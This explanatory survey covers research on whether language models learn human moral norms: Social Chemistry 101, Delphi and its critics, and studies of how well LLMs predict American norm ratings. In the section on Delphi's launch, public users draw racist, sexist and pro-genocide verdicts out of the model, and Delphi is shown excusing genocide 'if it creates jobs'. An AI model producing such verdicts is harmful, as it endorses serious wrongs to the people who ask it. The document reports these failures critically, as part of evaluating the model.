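A worker can be wrong about the law. Some American states ban holding a phone while driving and others don't, so you can't tell whether two workers are both right by checking whether their labels match. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that the "tolerated" label in particular depends on where workers live and how well they know the law.

Assumed legality also depends on enforcement, which people learn about informally. Perkins describes interviews with resident advisers, published by Earl Rubington in 1990. Resident advisers are older students who are supposed to enforce drinking rules in American dormitories, but these advisers taught residents to drink behind closed doors and keep the noise down. A student in such a dormitory would have good reason to call underage drinking "tolerated", while a student in a stricter one might call it "illegal".

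People can also feel pressure because they misjudge what their peers approve of. In the 1986 study, over three-quarters of the students thought getting drunk was never acceptable or acceptable only in limited circumstances. Yet almost two-thirds of these same students believed their peers accepted frequent drunkenness, or drunkenness that interfered with studies and other duties. Later surveys found misperceptions of similar size. These students could honestly report pressure to drink even though hardly any of their classmates meant to exert it.

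The wording of the pressure question adds some noise, since "you (or those you know)" lets a worker report someone else's experience, and a worker's family and friends may push in opposite directions. Felt pressure also varied slightly with how the worker's state votes. The labels are useful for teaching a model what some Americans around 2020 believed about their surroundings, but they don't establish what was legal or how people behaved.

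### Did the early models learn the two dimensions?

Human raters also scored how well the Neural Norm Transformer's actions matched the pressure and legality labels that Forbes and colleagues had requested. The score is micro-F1, which is the share of matching cases when a label has a single right answer.

| What the raters judged | Cultural pressure | Legality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random action, against the requested labels | 0.21 | 0.74 |
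| GPT-2 XL trained on the corpus alone | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| A random action, against its own labels | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The last row comes from the easier version of the test, in which models chose their own labels. The random baseline in that version appears to be a human-written action with the labels a worker originally gave it, so the score of 0.53 is roughly how often new raters agree with the original worker about cultural pressure. If so, GPT-2 XL did fairly well, covering about two-thirds of the distance from a random action (0.21) to human-labelled ones (0.53).

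The version of GPT-2 XL without pretraining was trained on the same labelled examples but no other text, and it barely beat the random action. GPT-2 XL therefore seems to have learned about cultural pressure largely from ordinary text, although the version without pretraining also wrote less relevant actions, which would lower its score anyway. The small pretrained model did no better, so size mattered as well.

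On legality, GPT-2 XL scored the same as a random action. The random score is high because most everyday acts are legal. Suppose 85% of the requested labels are "legal" and 85% of random actions are too. Then both are "legal" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of cases, and a few chance matches on the other labels bring the total close to 74%. The result doesn't show whether GPT-2 XL knew anything about the law, because the researchers didn't report a separate score for requests for an illegal act. The model scored 0.82 when it could choose its own labels, but it may have done so by often choosing "legal", which is right for most actions.

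### Predicting how other people will react

Cultural pressure depends on the reaction a person expects from others for breaking a norm. Researchers call the norms about such reactions metanorms. Reasoning about them is second-order social reasoning, because it concerns how others respond to a violation as well as whether the act is wrong. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this reasoning, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since replaced these.

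The researchers took 450 norm violations from Social Chemistry 101, about 90 for each moral foundation, and had 871 American raters judge three each. The raters said what an observer would do and should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and staying away. The observer was a close friend or relative, a coworker or acquaintance, or a stranger.

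People's answers depended heavily on how close the relationship was. Doing nothing made up 22% of responses for close friends and relatives, 38% for coworkers and acquaintances, and 60% for strangers. Direct confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the same groups. Raters also distinguished between what happens and what ought to happen, expecting gossip but not endorsing it.

The models predicted gossip and confrontation where people expected inaction, although most models shifted towards inaction for strangers. Some of the smaller open models overestimated gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what an observer should do, the models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. Someone who asks a chatbot how colleagues will react to a missed birthday party may therefore worry more than they need to.

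Rai and colleagues also reduced the task to a yes-or-no prediction of whether the observer would impose any sanction. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted sanctions that people also expected) with recall (the share of expected sanctions that the model predicted). Models averaged 0.69 on "would" and 0.62 on "should" for close relationships, and 0.56 and 0.46 for coworkers and acquaintances. The researchers conclude that models are better at picking up patterns in behaviour than at representing what a community thinks people ought to do.

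That may be right, but F1 also falls when sanctions become rarer. If a sanction counts as the positive answer, a model that always predicts a sanction has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of cases in which people expect a sanction. F1 is then 0.67 when p is 50% and 0.46 when p is 30%. Part of the drop could therefore reflect people's preference for doing nothing. The "should" question also may not measure a second-order belief, because raters can answer it with their own opinion.

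The finding that models overpredict punishment is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on F1. But it comes from comparing models' predictions with people's expectations rather than with observed reactions. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how much others enforce norms. If the raters did so here, the models' predictions are even further from what actually happens.

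### Breaking the law for a stranger or for one's child

An act can stay equally illegal while people's judgment of it changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) give the example of a law-abiding person who might refuse to smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but do it for their own child. They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not break the law". They then changed the description in one of three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close.

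The researchers asked each question 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, to estimate the probability that the model would choose to break the rule. The measure of sensitivity is

shift = P(break the rule | changed description) − P(break the rule | original description).

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. For "Do not break the law", spelling out the benefits raised the probability of breaking it by an average of 10.5 percentage points, describing suffering vividly by 7.3, and adding a close relationship by 4.5. The models seem to treat illegality as a serious consideration that others can partly offset. The study measures the models' own judgments, not their estimates of what a population thinks.

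Across all the rules, strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones. The fitted line for the benefits version is 0.07 + 1.07 × the original probability, so a model that originally broke the rule 20% of the time would break it about 28% of the time with the benefits described.

In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, a close relationship had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3). This is the reverse of the models' order for law-breaking. The comparison is loose, because the human figures pool four rules and 86% of the respondents had a European cultural background. Still, it suggests that a model could agree with people when the patient is a stranger but underestimate how much their judgment shifts when the patient is their child. Agreement on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to agreement on the shifts. For example,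 OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61.

Sauter and Schirmer also adjusted the sensitivity of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to context without retraining it. They recorded its internal activations at the end of each dilemma with and without the added context, and took a weighted average of the differences. Adding a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answered made it more sensitive to context, and subtracting it made the model less sensitive. The adjustment lowered scores on general benchmarks by one to three percentage points. They suggest that a legal assistant might need low sensitivity and a personal assistant more. The people in the survey treated the stranger and the child differently, so a model with no sensitivity to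 relationships would not match their judgments.

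## Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million American moral judgments

Delphi is a language model that predicts how Americans would judge an everyday act. For "Ignoring my boss's phone call during working hours", its answer was "It's wrong". When the description added that the employee was in a meeting, the answer changed to "It's okay". Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, some of whom had built Social Chemistry 101, put Delphi online in October 2021. Their earlier model, the Neural Norm Transformer, wrote rules that a reader still had to weigh against each other. Delphi gives a verdict, so its agreement with people is easier to measure, but the verdicts also made it far more controversial.

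Jiang, Hwang and colleagues first described the model in *Delphi* (2021), which they revised in July 2022 to answer their critics. Their 2025 paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, added comparisons with newer models and experiments with explicit moral rules.

### The Commonsense Norm Bank

The researchers built Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, entirely from four existing datasets. They used templates to turn each entry into questions and answers.

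| Source | What it contains | Items in the Norm Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Moral and immoral actions in short stories | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios chosen to have a clear answer | 20,948 |

A fifth dataset supplied 28,296 comparisons between two acts, but the researchers later said that Delphi was not meant for comparisons.

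One rule from Social Chemistry 101 could produce six items. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became a statement for the model to accept, and the reversed version, "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", became a statement to reject. The other four described the action with or without its original situation, each time as a phrase and as a question. The totals are consistent with about 240,000 rules treated this way. Each story in Moral Stories produced twelve items by the same method, so the 1.7 million judgments come from only about 300,000 separate human ones.

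For Social Chemistry 101, the Norm Bank keeps the judgment that workers copied from the rule, but leaves out their labels for anticipated agreement, cultural pressure and legality. A rule that its labeller thought almost everyone would accept therefore counts the same as one that its labeller thought hardly anyone would accept. Most items record what one rule writer thought, and where the source datasets report workers' demographics, the workers were mostly white Americans.

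### How the model produces a verdict

The researchers built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that a team including some of them had already trained on six sets of common-sense questions. They used it because moral judgment often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, recognizing that nobody should tell a child to touch a live socket with a coin requires connecting coins, electricity and injury. The common-sense training made little difference. Delphi answered good-or-bad questions correctly 93.5% of the time with it and 93.3% without it.

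They then trained the model on the Norm Bank for about three days. As with the Neural Norm Transformer, training raised the probability the model gave to the recorded text, here the workers' judgment of each situation.

Delphi answers with a label and a short phrase. For a described act, the label is "good", "discretionary" (up to the individual) or "bad", and the phrase might be "it's rude" or "you shouldn't". For a statement, the label is "agree" or "disagree". Given "women cannot be scientists", Delphi produced the label "disagree" and a phrase saying that women can.

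Delphi was built to predict the usual judgment of an act rather than the spread of opinion about it. Users get only one answer, so they can't tell whether people are almost evenly divided over an act or nearly all condemn it.

### The appeal to Rawls

Much earlier work on machine ethics was "top-down", starting with principles such as the Golden Rule. Delphi, like Social Chemistry 101, is "bottom-up" and starts with people's judgments about cases. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, machines are bad at applying abstract rules when the rules conflict. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, for example, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting loved ones, and neither rule determines which takes priority. Second, researchers who choose the principles impose their own values on the system.

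Jiang and colleagues see a philosophical precedent in the "decision procedure for ethics" that the American political philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. As they describe it, a philosopher would present many moral situations to many people and look for patterns in their judgments, to filter out individual quirks. The philosopher could then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called explications, and apply them to new situations. Rawls never carried out the procedure. Delphi is meant to do this on a large scale, with crowd workers supplying the judgments and a neural network finding the patterns.

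Delphi resembles Rawls's method in collecting moral judgments and finding patterns in them, but it doesn't state principles. Rawls's philosopher states principles that other people can read and dispute. Delphi's training produces 11 billion numbers, which the model uses to extend the patterns to new cases. Nobody knows what principle it is applying, so a person who rejects one of its verdicts has no stated reason to argue against.

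Rawls later changed the method. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) argues that ethical theory has to "work from both ends", because widely shared judgments can be prejudiced. In this method, called reflective equilibrium, a firm judgment about a case can show that a principle is wrong, but principles of justice can also be used to correct popular judgments. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only the bottom-up half, which starts from judgments about cases.

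### What the 92.8% measures

On items held out from training, Delphi scored 92.8%. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. All these models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

The two GPT-3 scores also measure different things. According to the breakdown in the 2021 paper, 92.8% and 82.8% are averages of how often new crowd workers found the model's written answers plausible, while 60.2% is an average of how often GPT-3 picked the recorded label. When both models are scored on labels, GPT-3 improved from 60% to about 76% with examples, and Delphi scored about 96%.

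The results for described acts show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure (%) | Delphi | GPT-3, 30 examples | GPT-3, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct label out of good, discretionary and bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 |
| Correct label with good and discretionary merged | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 |
| Written answer on the same side as the recorded one | 94.6 | 78.8 | not tested |
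| Written answer plausible to new raters | 91.2 | 83.9 | not tested |

The test favours Delphi because its items came from the same datasets, workers and templates as Delphi's training items. Delphi could learn how these workers used the labels from over a million examples, while GPT-3 saw at most 30. Someone new to the task might reasonably call eating an apple "good", when the expected label is "discretionary".

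In the last two rows of the table, Delphi leads GPT-3 by 15.8 points when the standard is the recorded answer, but by only 7.3 points when new raters judge whether the answers are plausible. Apparently, other people found some of GPT-3's "errors" acceptable. The new raters were also workers on Mechanical Turk, so even the smaller lead might not hold among Americans in general.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need a "moral textbook" because ordinary training teaches them too little about morality. Their results give some reason to doubt this. A smaller version of the model reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,400 items. That is too few to cover everyday morality, so it is more likely that the model had already learned most of the norms from ordinary text and the examples taught it how to express them in the expected form. GPT-3's improvement with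 30 examples suggests the same.

The type of example also mattered. Training on a mixture of simple and detailed situations gave 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for a set of simple situations seven times as large.

### Killing a bear to save a child

To test whether Delphi could account for circumstances, the researchers wrote 259 situations by varying the details of simple acts. In the best-known example, Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

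Delphi was right about 88.7% of the 259 situations, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 with three examples and 72.6% with 30. The 2025 paper reports a lead of 16.1 points, which is based on GPT-3's lower score. The lead over its higher score is 13.3 points. GPT-3's first verdict tended to stay the same as details were added. Both models gave negative verdicts on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's became positive when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. When a detail changed people's judgment, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the same amount.

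The researchers chose these situations themselves. Jiang and colleagues also report that Delphi's judgments changed with details that should have made no difference. Delphi judged practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It correctly judged that killing a bear was wrong, as was killing a cute bear, but it answered incorrectly for an ugly bear.

In some of its errors, Delphi excused serious crimes. It condemned genocide but found "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. It found torturing a cat "in secret" cruel but accepted it "if others don't see it". Delphi had evidently learned that these acts are wrong, but adding a phrase that usually accompanies good or harmless acts could reverse its verdict. A model that relies partly on how pleasant the added words are can treat creating jobs as a justification for genocide, just as saving a child is a justification for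 killing a bear. Delphi did better when the added words described the crime. For example, it called driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car bad.

### Tests of social bias and cultural awareness

To test Delphi for social bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as women, homeless people and people from North Korea. This gave 8,094 statements like "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement by Delphi with a statement as bias.

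Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The rate was 6.07% for identities based on social class and wealth, 1.81% for those based on country of origin, and zero for those based on gender and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

This fall suggests that many of the disagreements were not about what people deserve. "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be read as a claim about North Korean law, in which case disagreeing may be correct. The test is therefore a poor measure of prejudice. It probably exaggerates prejudice against people living under repressive governments, and it could miss prejudice unrelated to legal rights, such as treating a stranger as dangerous because of race.

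Jiang and colleagues give only a few hand-picked examples of Delphi's cultural awareness. Delphi judged a kiss on the cheek to be a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, which they count as correct. It also accepted the greeting in Qatar, which they count as an error, and judged eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. Almost none of the training items concern other countries' customs, so Delphi probably learned about the French greeting from T5's original training text. Where that text didn't help, Delphi seems to have fallen back on the American answer, but so few examples can't show how often this happened.

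### The public launch

In October 2021 the Allen Institute opened a website where anyone could type in a situation and get Delphi's verdict. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, two philosophers writing for the Carnegie Council, report that visitors soon found they could easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, and shared them on social media. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required visitors to tick three boxes accepting its terms before asking anything.

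Other answers were merely silly. Delphi labeled it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children, presumably because it was trained on judgments that violence is wrong. It rated spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as acceptable, and only $15 billion as unacceptable. An update to version 1.0.4 removed some of the worst answers, though the new terms included a warning that Delphi could still produce offensive ones.

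The researchers admitted in a blog post that they had made mistakes and had not expected users to try so hard to expose the model's limits. Their own testing had given them little warning. The paper they released with the website reported that Delphi generally treated marginalised and majority groups alike in a test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the test used fixed templates, which were a poor substitute for thousands of people looking for failures.

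Allen and Karlan also criticise the researchers for dismissing the use of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic". They point out that scholars had spent two decades discussing top-down and bottom-up machine ethics and had explained why neither would be enough alone. Allen co-wrote one of the main books on the subject. The 2025 paper, co-written by the philosopher Regina Rini, cites that book and supports combining the two approaches.

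### Adding rules from the top down

The researchers tried two ways of adding the top-down half of Rawls's method, which Delphi lacked. For the first, Delphi+, they took 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into Delphi's website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Crowd workers corrected Delphi's answers, and the researchers added the corrected answers to the training data. Disagreement with the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed about the same. However, only the choice of topics was top-down. Crowd workers still supplied the judgments, so a prejudice that most of them shared would remain.

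The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, uses explicit rules. They come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality and include "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Jiang and colleagues say that they chose Gert's list to show that the method works, and that other lists would do. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system works as follows:

1. It rewrites the description in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
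2. Delphi judges each version and each part. A second model infers likely causes and effects, and the system uses these to decide which of Gert's rules apply.
3. The system collects all the judgments and marks each pair that conflict.
4. It discards judgments to remove conflicts while keeping as many as it can, then takes a majority vote among the rest.

To decide which judgments to discard, the system maximises

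Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgment i and 0 if it discards it, and wᵢ is the judgment's weight. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system discards at least one of the two. Discarding a judgment therefore subtracts its weight from the score but adds one point for each conflict this removes.

Jiang and colleagues gave a weight of 3 to Delphi's judgments of the whole situation and a weight of 1 to its judgments of the parts and to the moral rules. The system gains by discarding a rule that conflicts with two of the judgments it keeps, but it gains by discarding a judgment of the whole situation only if that judgment conflicts with four. The researchers call the rules top-down constraints, but they work more like votes, and "Do not kill" is easier to overrule than Delphi's judgment of the whole situation.

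Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the website and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its clearest advantage is that a person can inspect the judgments behind a verdict and change a rule that seems wrong. This partly supplies what Delphi lacked compared with Rawls's procedure, although the most heavily weighted judgments still come from a network that outputs no reasons.

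### Is Delphi's verdict only a description?

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes people's moral judgments and does not tell anyone what is right. Talat, Blix and colleagues reply in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that a model that issues moral judgments can't avoid being normative, meaning that it sets standards for how people ought to act. Delphi gives answers like "It's wrong", which condemn the act rather than report that most of the workers whose judgments it was trained on think the act is wrong.

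They also object to averaging moral judgments. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the true weight. This worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, but moral judgments can't be checked this way. An average of moral opinions mostly reflects the status quo, which in parts of Europe, for example, would include hostility to Roma people.

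Even if there were a moral truth to find, the average of people's judgments could be misleading. Suppose each person's judgment is the truth plus a shared error b and a personal error of typical size σ. The average of n judgments then differs from the truth by roughly b, give or take σ/√n. As n grows, the personal errors cancel out but the shared error remains. A prejudice common to most crowd workers is a shared error, so collecting another million judgments from them wouldn't remove it.

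Talat and colleagues believe that societies work out their ethics through debate, so people must be able to challenge a judgment and hold someone responsible for it. Crowd workers can be held responsible for their own judgments, but not for Delphi's verdict on a new case, which none of them made. Delphi can't be held responsible either. Greater accuracy wouldn't change this, so Talat and colleagues call such models unsafe at any accuracy. They recommend treating AI like a seat belt, which protects people without any sense of morality.

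In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. The survey records the most common opinions without endorsing them, and they say we can read Delphi's answers the same way. The claim that people ought to follow the majority needs a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues don't offer. They also warn against using Delphi for advice.

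This is a good reply to the claim that producing a moral sentence is always normative. If the website had introduced every answer with "American crowd workers would probably say", few people would have taken the answers as commands. But the World Values Survey names the population and gives the percentage who hold each opinion, while Delphi gives only the verdict. The researchers recognise that people tend to read intentions into a model's words, so they had reason to expect some users to take the verdicts as moral advice regardless of the disclaimer.

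The reply is also hard to reconcile with how the researchers used Delphi. In one experiment, a model wrote short stories one sentence at a time, and Delphi picked the most morally acceptable of five candidate sentences, so its verdicts served as a standard for what the story should contain. The work on bias raises a similar problem. If American workers are prejudiced against poor people, an accurate description of their views should include the prejudice, but Jiang and colleagues treat it as an error and try to train it away. That is reasonable for a system that people will use, but it is not description. They partly concede this when they call their aims "primarily descriptive", with allowances for countering social bias.

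Talat and colleagues also argue that a model can't derive a coherent ethics from conflicting judgments. The reply to this objection is stronger. Scientists often start with measurements that disagree, and reflective equilibrium starts with conflicting intuitions, so contradictory inputs don't rule out a consistent result. But people reach reflective equilibrium by giving reasons and changing their minds, whereas Delphi learns which answer is most likely. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way that philosophical methods like reflective equilibrium require.

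They say less about responsibility. They write that humans should decide whether and how to use a system like Delphi, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. This gives the system's developers and users some responsibility for it, but a person who disagrees with a verdict still has nobody to ask for the reasons behind it.

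## How well current models predict American everyday norms

A language model can estimate what a named population thinks, whereas Delphi's verdicts were not tied to any particular population. Recent models make these estimates very accurately for Americans. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, had four models estimate how appropriate Americans find behaviour such as flirting at a job interview, and compared the estimates with ratings from 555 people. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any individual's ratings were.

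### The 555 scenarios

The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, singing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The number of participants was also 555. Some scenarios, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, are so odd that few people can ever have written down a rule about them.

The participants were Americans recruited in January 2023 through Prolific, a website that finds people for research. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

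The models estimated other people's judgments, whereas the human participants gave their own. The researchers asked each model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged the answers.

### Ranking a model among people

To rank a model, the researchers measured how far each rater's answers were from the average human rating. The measure is the mean absolute error,

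MAE = (1/n) Σ |aⱼ − mⱼ|,

where aⱼ is the rater's answer for scenario j, mⱼ is the average human rating and n is the number of scenarios. If a participant answers 2, 9 and 5 for scenarios with averages of 3.5, 8 and 5.5, the distances are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the error is 1. A model outperforms every participant whose error is larger than its own.

| Model | Error, decimals allowed | Error, whole numbers | People outperformed, decimals allowed | People outperformed, whole numbers |
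| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's summary reports 100% for GPT-4.5, but for the other three models it reports the figures based on whole-number answers. Participants could only answer in whole numbers, and two of the 555 did better than GPT-4.5 when its answers were also rounded. Rounding adds less than 0.1 to any model's error, so the decimals don't explain why the models do well.

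GPT-5 has a larger error than GPT-4.5, but its estimates explain slightly more of the variation in the human averages (91% against 89%). Apparently it was a little better at ordering the scenarios, though a little worse at placing them on the scale. This can happen because a constant shift in the ratings doesn't affect their correlation with the human averages. A model that rated everything exactly one point too high would have a perfect correlation and an error of 1.

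Newer models have since replaced all four. The results also cover only Americans. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that models were much less reliable at predicting how norms differ between societies.

### Why individuals do badly at matching an average

A participant's error in this study measures how far their opinions are from the average, and is only weak evidence of how well they could guess what other people think. Suppose half of Americans rate kissing at the movies 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error. Every person is off by 2, though nobody has misunderstood anything.

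The typical standard error of a scenario's average rating was 0.32, which with 40 ratings implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, more than twice GPT-4.5's average error of 0.68. Because the survey averages come from samples, even perfect knowledge of American opinion would leave an error of about 0.26, which is still well below GPT-4.5's.

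Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is more a report of a shared standard than a personal preference, so the people and the models were estimating the same thing. That seems right for belching in church but less convincing for swearing at a football game. Someone might see no harm in swearing there but know that many others mind, and has to choose which to report.

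Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, says the comparison is rigged in favour of humans because what humans typically say defines the right answers. This is true of humans as a group, whose average has zero error by definition, but the scoring rule puts each individual at a disadvantage because any difference from that average counts as error.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which a model answers two separate questions about each of 4,407 statements: whether it agrees, and whether it thinks most people would. Its "consensus" score is how often its own answer matches the majority opinion, and its "awareness" score is how often it correctly predicts that opinion. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(consensus × awareness), so a model with 90% on one and 40% on the other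 gets 60%.

A model's rank also depends on the task. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* describes a comparison in which models ranked, on average, in the top quarter of human annotators at spotting moral content in texts. The average annotator missed the moral content in more than half of the texts that had it.

### When people estimate the average too

In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task. They used the same 555 scenarios as the earlier study, but asked both 320 people and six models to estimate the average American rating. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the unequal tasks in the earlier study don't fully explain their advantage.

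Many people gave extreme, right-or-wrong answers even when asked for an average. This is nearly always a mistake, because an average is close to 0 only if almost everyone chooses 0. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from handling averages better, which is more a statistical skill than a social one.

Averaging the people's estimates made them much more accurate, because different people made different mistakes. Averaging the models' estimates helped little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Combinations of people and models did better than either alone.

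The 2025 study shows what some of the models' mistakes look like. Here a minus sign means that the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did:

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
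| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest some explanations for the models' errors. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is the least disturbing way to talk in a cinema. Books and films may show kissing in cinemas more often than real audiences would like. "Reading in church" could mean reading a novel, but the participants probably thought of hymns and scripture. The researchers wonder whether such errors reflect limits on what anyone can learn about norms from text alone. The table gives only mixed support for this. GPT-5 overestimated how appropriate people find reading in church and was almost exactly right about reading in class, so at least some of these errors were specific to particular models.

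The effect of shared mistakes on an average can be calculated. If n raters each have errors of typical size σ, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is about

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Between pairs of the four models, the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.49. Averaging four such models removes about 21% of the error, and averaging any number of them could never remove more than about 30%. Four people with unrelated errors would remove half of theirs, and a hundred would remove 90%. (All the models are compared with the same slightly inaccurate survey averages, which makes their errors look more alike than they are, but this accounts for a correlation of only about 0.1.)

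Adding people helps because they don't share the models' mistakes. If several models all rate mumbling at the movies too low, another model will probably do the same, while a group of cinemagoers will raise the estimate. *Wisdom from Diversity* describes a similar pattern with news headlines chosen to elicit bias. Simply averaging several models could make the bias worse, but mixed crowds of people and models were less biased and more accurate.

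### Changing the meaning with a few words

A model might also match people on well-known examples without responding to what the words mean. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). In an earlier study by Dillion and colleagues (2023), GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. The 2025 paper reworded 30 of those scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words.

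In all, 374 Americans rated either the original or the rewritten scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur rated both versions. Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments.

| Original → rewritten | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
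| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 (GPT-3.5) to 0.64 (Llama) on the rewritten ones. People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur's training on millions of answers from psychology experiments made almost no difference.

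The fall in correlation is less dramatic than it looks, because the original scenarios were too easy. All 30 are clearly good or bad, and none has an average human rating between −1.96 and 2.40. A rater who gave +3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one would correlate with the human averages at 0.99, as well as the best models did. Many of the rewritten scenarios fall in the middle of the scale, where sorting acts into good and bad isn't enough to predict the ratings. The ratings in the 555-scenario studies also cover the whole scale, so a high correlation there is more impressive.

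However, the easiness of the original scenarios can't explain why the models' ratings changed so little when the wording changed. GPT-4o-mini rated the shaving and shaming versions similarly. People sometimes missed a change too. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", presumably because some of them read "into" as "across".

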